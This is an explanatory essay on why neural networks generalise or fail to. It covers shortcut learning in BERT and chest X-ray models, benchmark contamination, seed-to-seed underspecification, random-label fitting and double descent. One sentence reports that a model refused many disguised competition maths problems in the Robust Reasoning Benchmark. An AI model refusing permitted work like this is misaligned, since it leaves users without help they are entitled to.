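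BERT probably failed despite being able to represent the relevant grammar. Other tests had shown that it could tell subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% on pairs that swap the two, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, BERT scored 100% on new pairs of the same kinds. The improvement carried over only partly to kinds of sentence they had left out. On another group's test of comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", the extra training raised BERT's score on non-entailment pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

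Larger models later overcame the crudest shortcut, lexical overlap. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) reports that an early version of GPT-4 got 92 to 94% right on pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, but only 46 to 48% on subsequence pairs and 35 to 49% on constituent pairs. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to current models.

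### Why training favours such cues

Suppose a question has two equally common answers and a cue predicts the right one 95% of the time. A network that ignores the input has an average loss of 0.69. If it learns only the cue, its loss falls to 0.20. That is most of the possible improvement, and only the 5% of examples where the cue is wrong still provide a strong training signal to learn anything better.

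Training on MultiNLI penalised the lexical overlap shortcut much less. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it, out of 392,702. Getting all 261 right would improve training accuracy by less than 0.07 percentage points. Of these, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a network can learn to answer "contradiction" in such cases and keep the shortcut for everything else. An overparameterised network could also memorise the exceptions.

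Accidental cues are often easier to learn, too. Spotting the word "nobody" is much simpler than working out who paid whom. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes a general tendency of deep networks to learn easier features instead of those that define the object, as long as the easier ones are enough to get the labels right. The training score doesn't penalise a network for using an irrelevant cue. A person knows that a sentence isn't false just because it contains "nobody", but that knowledge comes from outside the dataset.

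### X-rays that show which hospital they came from

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network as an outside test. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

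They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources and 0.815 on Indiana's.

Rating every Mount Sinai X-ray as more suspicious than every NIH one, without looking at any lungs, scored 0.861. This works because roughly nine in ten pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH.

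Networks can easily identify where an X-ray comes from. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue described in the preprint of their study, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, is the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, which differs between hospitals. The network could also identify the source without the token. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per X-ray were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Another network could tell without error whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai came from a ward or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more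 common on the wards.

Much of the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 probably reflects an inflated score on X-rays from the hospitals used in training. The same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, since identifying the hospital doesn't help to rank two X-rays from the same one. Its Indiana score was also no lower than the Indiana scores of networks trained on a single source (0.725 and 0.756).

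A further experiment suggests that the cue can also make the network perform worse at an outside hospital. Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each source and pneumonia in 5% of them overall. With the same rate at both sources, the network scored 0.739 inside and 0.732 outside. When they chose patients so that the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the inside score rose to 0.899 and the outside score fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the outside scores are imprecise, but the fall is what one would expect if the network relied more on identifying the hospital and less on signs of disease in the lungs.

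The same thing happened in a more extreme form early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Many research groups took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such data and found that they lost half their predictive performance at new hospitals. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the networks' outputs more than swapping random patches of the same size.

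These cues come from how people collected the pictures. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast that would reveal the diagnosis. It found these differences in a public collection put together by computer scientists, but not in the three curated by medical professionals.

### Why the usual test misses an artefact

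An artefact appears in held-out examples as well as training ones, like the pastures in the cow photographs, so testing on held-out examples can't reveal that a network has learned it. Ordinary overfitting does show up in this test, because the network has picked up quirks of its particular training examples and does worse on others. Zech and colleagues make this distinction about their own results, which all come from X-rays that the networks had not trained on.

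The usual remedies for overfitting, such as simpler models and more data, may not help either. DeGrave and colleagues tried much simpler models, including a logistic regression, and performance fell at least as much at new hospitals. More data from the same source would contain the same cue. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also warns that adding data doesn't necessarily help, and names shortcut learning as a major reason early COVID-19 models were not fit for clinical use.

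Testing at another hospital is better, but it can miss cues that both hospitals share. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If men are infected more often at both hospitals, a network can score above chance at both without detecting any disease.

Another check is to withhold the part of the input that should be necessary, as Gururangan and colleagues did with the premise. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions from six picture-based benchmarks without the pictures. The models kept on average 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy, and often described pictures they had not been shown. Some of this is luck, since a model that gets 75% right with the pictures would keep a third of that accuracy by guessing among four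 answers. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) compares models with chance directly, on 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the picture. Without the pictures, most models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out questions, it beat all the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because the model couldn't see the X-rays, its score doesn't measure skill at reading them.

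### Familiar puzzles with a changed detail

Large language models are trained on so much text that it probably includes most famous puzzles and their solutions. Researchers can test whether a model is relying on a remembered solution by changing a detail so that the solution no longer applies. In one example from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), the rabbits in Fibonacci's breeding problem are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, reinterpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and gave the usual growing sequence.

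This failure was common in 2025. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) found that subtle changes to elementary school problems often cut models' scores by more than half, and that long reasoning did not help. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered 97 famous puzzles to make them trivial, and every model did much better on the hard originals. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 25 logic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered ones.

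In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave newer models and 100 people the same 30 riddles and altered versions of them. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no trick explanation because Monday is three days after Friday.

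| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models and the people were about equally accurate (67.9% and 65.8%), but their errors followed opposite patterns. Memory seems to explain much of the models' pattern. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model did this, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

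Models can also rely on a sentence's grammatical pattern. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) describe a model that answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with the same sequence of parts of speech. They then trained OLMo-2 models on facts in which each topic had its own sentence pattern, much as each hospital had its own token. The largest model got 94% right with the usual pattern and 40% when the same facts appeared in another topic's pattern. This training set was artificial, and the effect in ordinary models varied. On questions from a version of SNLI, changing the pattern lowered OLMo-2-7B's score from 61% to 46%, but Llama 4 Maverick's only from 84% to 81%.

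Several of these failures have shrunk or disappeared in newer models. In the riddle study, Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted to most of the altered riddles and got 91% right overall. The researchers ran all nine models without extended reasoning, and the others might also have done better with it. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, disguised competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, such as by reversing the words or weaving two problems together, and told the models how to undo the disguise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro coped well. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the disguised problems, and some open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

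*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) revisited 100 school problems on which adding one clause had previously cut accuracy by up to 65%. The stronger models now mostly handle changes of format and wording, but they still fail on questions with an impossible premise, where the right response is to say there is no answer.

### Test items in the training data

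A model's training data sometimes includes the test itself, which researchers call contamination. The score then partly measures memorisation, even if the test contains no accidental cues. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test that OpenAI published in August 2024, consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. Many developers train their models on the same projects.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a setting with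 that name.

The test also marked some correct solutions as wrong, which lowered scores even as contamination raised them. OpenAI had engineers check 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, and 59.4% had serious flaws, such as rejecting correct solutions that used a different function name. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the newer test's tasks were broken too.

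### People take shortcuts too

People took shortcuts when writing the SNLI sentences, which created the dataset's artefacts, and they also take shortcuts when reading. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then said that Jerry had played the violin, the same mistake that the subsequence shortcut produces. In the riddle study, people often took real riddles literally and missed the trick. Geirhos and colleagues note that comparative psychology, education and linguistics have all described similar problems, and suggest that shortcut learning may be common to biological and artificial learners.

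Showing that people use shortcuts less than networks do therefore requires a fair test of both, not just evidence that networks use them. Several of these comparisons aren't fair. The crowd workers' 76% on HANS excludes 105 of the 200 participants because they got at least one of ten very easy control questions wrong. Those participants had spent about half as long on each question as the others. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring what careful readers can do, but the resulting score doesn't describe people in general.

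People and networks also learned the task differently. The networks learned what counts as entailment from MultiNLI, where judging by word overlap nearly always works. The crowd workers already knew English and had never trained on MultiNLI, so they had no reason to pick up its accidental cues. McCoy and colleagues made the test fairer to the networks in one respect, by using only verbs that appear in MultiNLI at least 50 times in each relevant construction. For a closer comparison, researchers could teach people an unfamiliar task using only examples that contain an artefact, then remove the artefact and see how many people fail.

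The riddles raise a similar problem. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, but the models had probably seen most of the riddles before. On the original riddles, people therefore had to work out the answer, while the models could remember it. On the altered riddles, a remembered answer could mislead only the models. People who know the original riddles might make the same mistake, but the study did not include them.

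## Models that tie on the test and differ in use

BERT's score of 0% on sentence pairs that swap subject and object was partly bad luck. Other copies of BERT, trained on the same sentences in a different order, got up to 66% of such pairs right, although they did about equally well on the ordinary test. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this situation underspecification and identify it as a key reason why models that test well behave badly in use.

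### A definition and a small example

Let F be the set of models that a training procedure could return, and R(f) the error of model f on new examples from the training source. If R* is the lowest error in the set, the near-best models are

F* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R* + ε },

where ε is a margin too small to matter, such as half a percentage point. Now take a second measure S(f), for example the error on pictures from another hospital. The procedure is underspecified with respect to S if S(f) varies widely within F*. The choice of S matters, because models that differ a lot on blurred pictures may all do equally well on faded ones.

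Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels using two cues, the shape of the animal (a) and the colour of the ground (b). Each cue is +1 for "cow" and −1 for "camel", and in training both always match the label y. The model answers "cow" if wₐa + w_b b is positive, and its loss is

ln(1 + exp(−y(wₐa + w_b b))).

Because a = b = y in every training photograph, the loss is always ln(1 + exp(−(wₐ + w_b))). Gradient descent therefore changes both weights by the same amount at every step, and the difference between them stays at its random initial value.

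Suppose one run starts with wₐ = 0.02 and w_b = −0.01, and training adds 4 to each, giving 4.02 and 3.99. A second run starts with the two values swapped and ends with 3.99 and 4.02. Both trained models classify every cow in a pasture correctly, with identical loss. For a cow on sand, where a = 1 and b = −1, the first model outputs 0.03 and classifies the animal as a cow, while the second outputs −0.03 and classifies it as a camel.

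More photographs of the same kind can't settle which rule is right. Both rules give every training label the same probability, so

P(shape | data) / P(ground | data) = P(shape) / P(ground),

whether there are ten photographs or ten million. A single labelled cow on sand would help a great deal. If the correct rule gives the right label 95% of the time, that photograph favours shape over ground by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1.

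### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT 100 times on MultiNLI and tested every copy on HANS, where judging by word overlap often gives the wrong answer. All the runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

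| Sentence pairs | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, held-out pairs | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, lexical overlap misleads | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – phrase such as "behind the manager" added | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| – passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| HANS, subsequence misleads | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, constituent misleads | 3% | 13% | 24% |

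Guessing would score 50% on HANS. These differences did not show up on the ordinary test, where two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

Some of the spread between runs can come from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs of a small BERT on a paraphrase task. Their error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated figure with unlimited test examples was only 0.21 points. Most of the apparent difference between runs was therefore chance, because the test was small. HANS has about 1,000 pairs of each type, so this kind of chance should add a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, far too little to explain a range from 0 to 66%.

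The copies seem to have learned different solutions. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that did relatively well on lexical overlap used grammar, while the others treated a sentence more or less as a bag of words. Researchers later found that the two groups' weights lie in separate basins, which are regions where the loss is low. Once a run has settled in one basin, further training is unlikely to move it to the other, because the loss rises in between.

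### Stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues look for such differences with stress tests, which measure something the ordinary test score leaves out. A stratified test breaks the score down by group, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test uses pictures from another source or distorted versions of the ordinary test pictures. A contrastive test changes one detail of an input, such as the gender of a pronoun, and checks whether the model's answer changes when it shouldn't.

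Fifty copies of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet and differing only in their random seed, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Thirty copies of a larger network, pretrained on about 300 million other pictures, averaged 86.2% on ordinary pictures and 55.5% on pixelated ones, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.8 points. But under strongly reduced contrast, the larger network's copies varied more than ResNet-50's, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points against 0.8.

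Models with the same average score can also disagree on individual pictures. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places, the ResNet-50 copies all scored close to 26%. Yet two copies gave different answers to about half of the pictures, compared with about a quarter of the ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. Part of this disagreement arises because two copies that both get a picture wrong can give different wrong answers.

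D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in medical imaging. They trained copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. On pictures from a type of camera not used in training, the copies did worse on average and differed more from one another. Copies of a network that identifies skin conditions had similar overall accuracy but differed in accuracy on particular skin types, so a hospital could unknowingly choose a copy that does worse for some of its patients.

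Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted the same speech recognition model six times on 460 hours of clean recordings. The six copies' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the same collection, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The copy that did best on the first test did worst on the second. For Black speakers in a third collection, the copies' error rates spanned 4.68 points, while the usual error bar for a single copy, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

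### When every copy fails

Copies of a model trained with different random seeds share their data, architecture and training goal. If they behave differently on a stress test, what they share must allow more than one solution. If every copy fails in the same way, something in the data or the learner is probably pushing them all towards the same solution.

A small change to the cow example produces such a failure. Suppose the colour of the ground enters the model as +4 or −4 instead of +1 or −1. Gradient descent now changes w_b four times as fast as wₐ, so a run that starts near zero might end with wₐ = 0.5 and w_b = 2. For a cow on sand, the model then computes 0.5 − 8 = −7.5 and outputs "camel", as does every other copy. A model that used only shape would still fit the training photographs, but gradient descent gives more weight to the larger input. Agreement between seeds therefore doesn't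 prove that the data determine the rule, since a learner with a different inductive bias might learn another one.

BERT showed both kinds of failure. On sentences with swapped subjects and objects, the best copy did far better than the average one, so a researcher could improve the result by picking a good seed. On passive sentences, no copy got more than 4% right. MultiNLI contains few examples that contradict the overlap shortcut, and McCoy and colleagues found that some kinds of these examples were apparently too rare or too hard for any of the 100 copies to learn.

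Even models with different architectures can fail on the same images. CORnet-S has feedback connections and was once considered the best model of the primate visual system. On pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, Geirhos and colleagues measured an error consistency of 0.71 between CORnet-S and an ordinary ResNet-50, but only 0.07 between CORnet-S and people. The likely cause is again that both networks were trained on ImageNet.

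### What can settle the choice

More data helps if it includes cases where the rules disagree. When Ginjala and colleagues went from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech, the spread between seeds grew by a factor of 1.37. Training for three passes over the 460 hours instead of one also increased it. Adding 500 hours of more varied recordings reduced the spread on most measures, but not all. This changed both the amount and the variety, and a smaller experiment designed to separate the two was inconclusive.

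Developers can also impose constraints, or train several copies and choose among them with a stress test. D'Amour and colleagues recommend basing the constraints and the stress test on what the application requires. This adds information that the ordinary test lacks, but someone has to know in advance which changes will matter.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, show how little the ordinary score can help. They trained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the models the cities' coordinates. Each model then learned a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that connect pairs of cities. The four cities in each training question were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the test questions mixed the two groups.

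The models' losses before the new task were within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, two were among the 15 that generalised best, about as many as expected by chance. Most models also did well on new questions of the kind they had trained on, whether or not they could answer the mixed ones.

The difference lay in the models' internal maps of the cities. In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park fed the true coordinates into the network, and accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17 to 90%. Shuffled coordinates, which gave each city a consistent but wrong location, left it at 17%. They then took two poor models and trained them to reproduce a good model's internal values, h₅, in the fifth layer by minimising

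‖h₅(poor model) − h₅(good model)‖².

These two models scored 28% and 27% on the mixed questions. A poor model trained instead to copy the good model's answers still scored about 7%, even though its answers became more like the good model's.

Feeding in true coordinates is a very strong inductive bias, and it worked because the coordinates were right. McCoy and colleagues suggest that stronger inductive biases could make copies of BERT more consistent. But a bias can make every copy agree on the wrong rule, as the shuffled coordinates and the cow example with the enlarged ground colour show.

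### Larger language models

Pretraining on more text might supply the missing information, and larger models do become more alike in some respects. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different random seeds. During training, the models first became more similar, then diverged sharply. The larger ones slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. Convergence was less reliable for rare words than for common ones, as one would expect if the remaining differences lie where data are scarce.

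Models can also arrive at the same behaviour in different ways. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared copies of a tiny language model, Pythia-14M, on words with several meanings. The copies learned to tell the meanings apart at much the same pace, but the components most responsible for this were in different layers. This kind of difference does no harm unless it makes the models behave differently on some later task or input.

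Fine-tuning can still produce large differences in bigger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when a 35-billion-weight model was fine-tuned repeatedly on identical data, the spread between runs was about twice the ±3.4 percentage points of uncertainty from a 1,000-question benchmark. When Ginjala and colleagues repeated their experiment with a speech model four times as large, three copies differed by 0.06 points on the familiar collection and 2.66 on Common Voice. The Common Voice spread is smaller than the 8.57 points for the smaller model, but three copies would normally span a narrower range than six. Even after correcting for this, the larger model's spread is only about half the smaller one's.

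It is hard to say whether any of this applies to the leading models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated pretraining 45 times, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, but their largest models had only 410 million weights. Repeating the pretraining of a leading model would be extremely expensive, so my best guess rests on the trend from small models, which suggests that larger models differ less on common material but still differ somewhat on rarer material.

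### Why people might agree with one another

McCoy and colleagues contrast the copies of BERT with children, who hear different sentences but tend to arrive at similar grammars. One explanation is that people share much of what guides their choice of rule when the data don't settle it. They have similar bodies, memory limits and inherited priors, and they grow up among similar objects. If so, two people should tend to pick the same rule even from examples that support several.

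In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) ran almost exactly the cow experiment on people. Participants learned to sort unfamiliar figures, built from coloured patches, into five categories. In each experiment, the figure's overall shape and a second cue, such as the colour of one segment, always indicated the same category during training. The test included figures in which the cues conflicted or only one was present.

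With three of the four second cues, people relied on shape. When only the second cue was present, they scored between 20 and 24%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. They still relied on shape when a fifth of the training figures had no meaningful shape and the second cue was right every time. A ResNet-50 mostly used the second cue, and used it almost exclusively when that cue was the better predictor. This was still true after the experimenters had trained the network on repainted pictures to make it rely more on shape and frozen all but its last layer.

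Shared limits probably explain part of this agreement. When Malhotra and colleagues removed the shape cue, people still could not learn to use the colour of one segment or the position of one patch. Telling them which cue to look for, and giving them three seconds per figure instead of one, didn't help. The network learned both cues easily. These experiments can't show whether the preference for shape is inherited, and the researchers cite evidence that intensive teaching can create this preference in very young children.

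The fourth cue paired with shape was the colour of the whole figure, which people find easy to use. Participants split almost evenly, with 13 relying on colour and 12 on shape. When colour became the better predictor, 18 relied on it and 7 still relied on shape. So when both cues were easy to use, people with similar bodies and surroundings settled on different rules, much as the copies of BERT did.

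People who share a language can also differ in their grammars. Korean speakers, for example, differ in an abstract part of theirs, the position of the verb in the structure of a clause. The sentences children hear contain little evidence about this position, and children's grammars do not follow their parents' on it. *Endogenous or exogenous?*, a reply to that finding, argues that the variation is compatible with both internal and external causes.

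People also agree less on difficult pictures than the hypothesis might suggest. Their average error consistency on silhouettes was 0.49, but Athreya and Malladi report values from 0.15 to 0.81 for individual pairs of people. People agree much more when they feel sure. On pictures that Reznik and colleagues designed to make robust classifiers disagree, answers that participants rated "certain" matched the majority answer among other viewers about 93% of the time.

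These figures are hard to compare with the spread between seeds, because copies of a network usually share all their training data and people never do. People can also agree without being right. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, nearly everyone ignored a cue that was always correct and relied on shape, which was sometimes missing. Outside the laboratory, relying on shape usually works well, since a cow has the same shape on a beach as in a field.

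## Fitting random labels and still generalising on real ones

A lookup table of the training examples and their labels is one of many solutions that fit a training set exactly, but it is useless for new examples. Training produces something like this table when the labels are random, but it usually produces a solution that generalises much better when they are real.

### The same networks on true and random labels

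The network with 1.6 million weights that fitted random labels was a small version of a design called Inception. It was one of four networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random labels. In the runs shown here, they switched off regularisation, the usual techniques for discouraging overfitting.

| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
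|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

Random labels carry no information about new pictures, so test accuracy stays at the 10% expected from guessing. Yet training on them took only slightly longer than on real labels and needed no change of settings. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes. Networks could even fit pictures made entirely of random pixels.

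These results defeat explanations based only on how much a model could fit. One standard measure of this is Rademacher complexity. For n training pictures and two classes, it is

average over random labels σ of [ the largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ],

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the largest value is taken over every classifier h that the network could become. The measure is near 0 if no setting of the weights can match random labels. It is 1 if some setting always matches them, and the classical guarantee of a small generalisation gap is then empty. Fitting random labels is almost a direct test of this measure, and the networks come out close to 1.

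The measure also doesn't depend on the labels, so it has the same value in both halves of the table. It therefore can't explain why the same Inception network has a generalisation gap of 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones.

Gradient descent found solutions that fit the random labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this also rules out the explanation that gradient descent only ever reaches a small, simple subset of the functions a network could represent. Regularisation doesn't explain generalisation either. Random cropping and a penalty on large weights raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.8% to 89.1%, a useful gain but too small to explain why the network generalises. The effect on ImageNet was larger, from 59.8% to 77.8%, but even 59.8% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

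A network can fit arbitrary labels without being huge. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For 50,000 pictures with 3,072 colour values each, that is 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the Inception network has.

All four networks fit the true labels perfectly, but their test accuracy ranges from 50.5% to 85.8%. Test accuracy therefore depends on which of the many exact fits a network learns, and this depends on its inductive bias.

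### An exact fit that does no harm

A small linear model shows how a learner can memorise a wrong label and still classify new items correctly. Take ten training items, each labelled +1 or −1. All ten share one feature with the value 1, such as the outline of a cow. Each also has a private feature of size √λ that no other item has, such as a scratch on one particular photograph. If the shared feature has weight w₀ and the private feature of item i has weight wᵢ, the model gives item i the score

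w₀ + √λ · wᵢ.

For an exact fit, this score must equal the label yᵢ for all ten items. That makes ten equations with eleven unknown weights, so there are infinitely many solutions. Zhang and colleagues show that gradient descent on a linear model, starting from zero, ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Each step adds some multiple of the training items to the weights, so the final weights are always a combination of those items. If αᵢ is the amount of item i in the combination, then w₀ is the sum of all the αᵢ, and wᵢ = √λ · αᵢ. The equations become

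yᵢ = w₀ + λαᵢ,

and adding up all ten gives

w₀ = (sum of the labels) / (10 + λ).

A new item has the shared feature and a private feature of its own. Training never changed that private feature's weight from zero, so the new item's score is w₀.

Now suppose the correct label is always +1, but one item is mislabelled as −1, and λ = 1. The labels add up to 8, so w₀ = 8/11, or about 0.73. The model fits the wrong label exactly, because the mislabelled item's private feature has a weight of −19/11, which gives that item a score of 8/11 − 19/11 = −1. Ordinary new items don't have that feature, so their score is 8/11, which is positive, and the model classifies them all correctly.

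If five items are labelled +1 and five −1, the labels add up to 0, so w₀ = 0. The private weights are then +1 or −1, so the model has stored all ten labels but has no basis for predicting a new item's label. Both fits are exact and use the same model and training procedure; only the labels differ, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

The model could also have fitted the nine-to-one labels by setting w₀ = 0 and storing each label in a private weight of ±1. The squares of those weights add up to 10, compared with about 4.2 for the solution that gradient descent finds. Using the shared feature gives a smaller sum because its single weight applies to all ten items.

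Small weights are not a reliable sign of good generalisation. In another experiment with a linear method, Zhang and colleagues processed handwritten digits with a wavelet filter before training. This halved the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, but the size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390. The preference for small weights helps in the example because the shared feature really does go with the label, but it would also favour a feature that goes with the label only by accident, such as a green background.

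### Double descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found that as models get larger, test error falls, rises, then falls again, a pattern they called double descent. Textbooks used to describe only the U-shaped part of this curve, where small models miss real patterns and larger ones fit accidents of the training set.

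In their main demonstration, a model learned to classify handwritten digits from 10,000 examples. It computed N random functions of each picture and learned one weight per function for each class. If several sets of weights fitted the training data exactly, the researchers chose the set with the smallest weights. As N grew, test error fell and then rose to a peak at N = 10,000, where the model could only just fit every training example and did no better than guessing on the test. With still more functions, the error fell again, to below its first minimum.

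The size of the weights also peaked at N = 10,000. At that threshold, only one set of weights fits every label exactly, and those weights may have to be large. Adding functions creates more exact fits, and the smallest weights that fit the labels exactly get smaller. In a simpler demonstration with ten points on a graph, the weights had a size of about 695 with 40 functions and 159 with 4,000, and the larger model's curve through the points was visibly smoother.

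Belkin and colleagues found the same shape with a two-layer network trained on 4,000 images of digits. Test error peaked at about 40,000 weights, which is the number of examples multiplied by the 10 classes. The network had that many weights with 50 hidden units. By this rule, a network would need about a billion weights to fit ImageNet exactly, so many ImageNet networks would still be below the peak. But the rule is rough, since Zhang and colleagues' network fitted 95% of ImageNet's random labels with far fewer weights.

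Said (2023), in *Double descent in human learning*, compares double descent with U-shaped learning in people, whose performance can get worse before it recovers. For example, many children first say "went", then "goed" once they learn the -ed rule, and later "went" again. The resemblance is loose, because Belkin and colleagues compared models of different sizes, whereas the child is one learner at different ages.

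### Where the noise can hide

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when fitting noisy data exactly does almost no harm. They studied linear models that predict a number, and chose the exact fit with the smallest weights. Whether this fit does much harm depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions.

Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs, sorted from the strongest direction to the faintest. Suppose the first k directions are strong and the rest are faint. Two formulas measure how many faint directions there effectively are:

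r = (Σ vᵢ) / vₖ₊₁ and R = (Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ²,

with all the sums running over the faint directions only. R is the same formula as the effective dimension that Salvatore and colleagues used for adversarial pictures. If the faint directions all have equal variance, r and R are both simply the number of them. The cut-off k is the smallest number for which r is at least some constant times n, the number of training examples. If σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, the extra error that the noise causes is, up to a constant factor,

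σ² · (k/n + n/R).

With 1,000 examples, ten strong directions and a million equally faint ones, the bracket is 0.01 + 0.001. The model fits all the noise, but the noise adds only about 1% of its own variance to the error on new examples (again up to a constant), because each faint direction absorbs a tiny part of the noise and new examples hardly vary in those directions. If there are only about as many directions as examples, all equally strong, the noise adds error comparable to its own variance, as happens at the peak of double descent.

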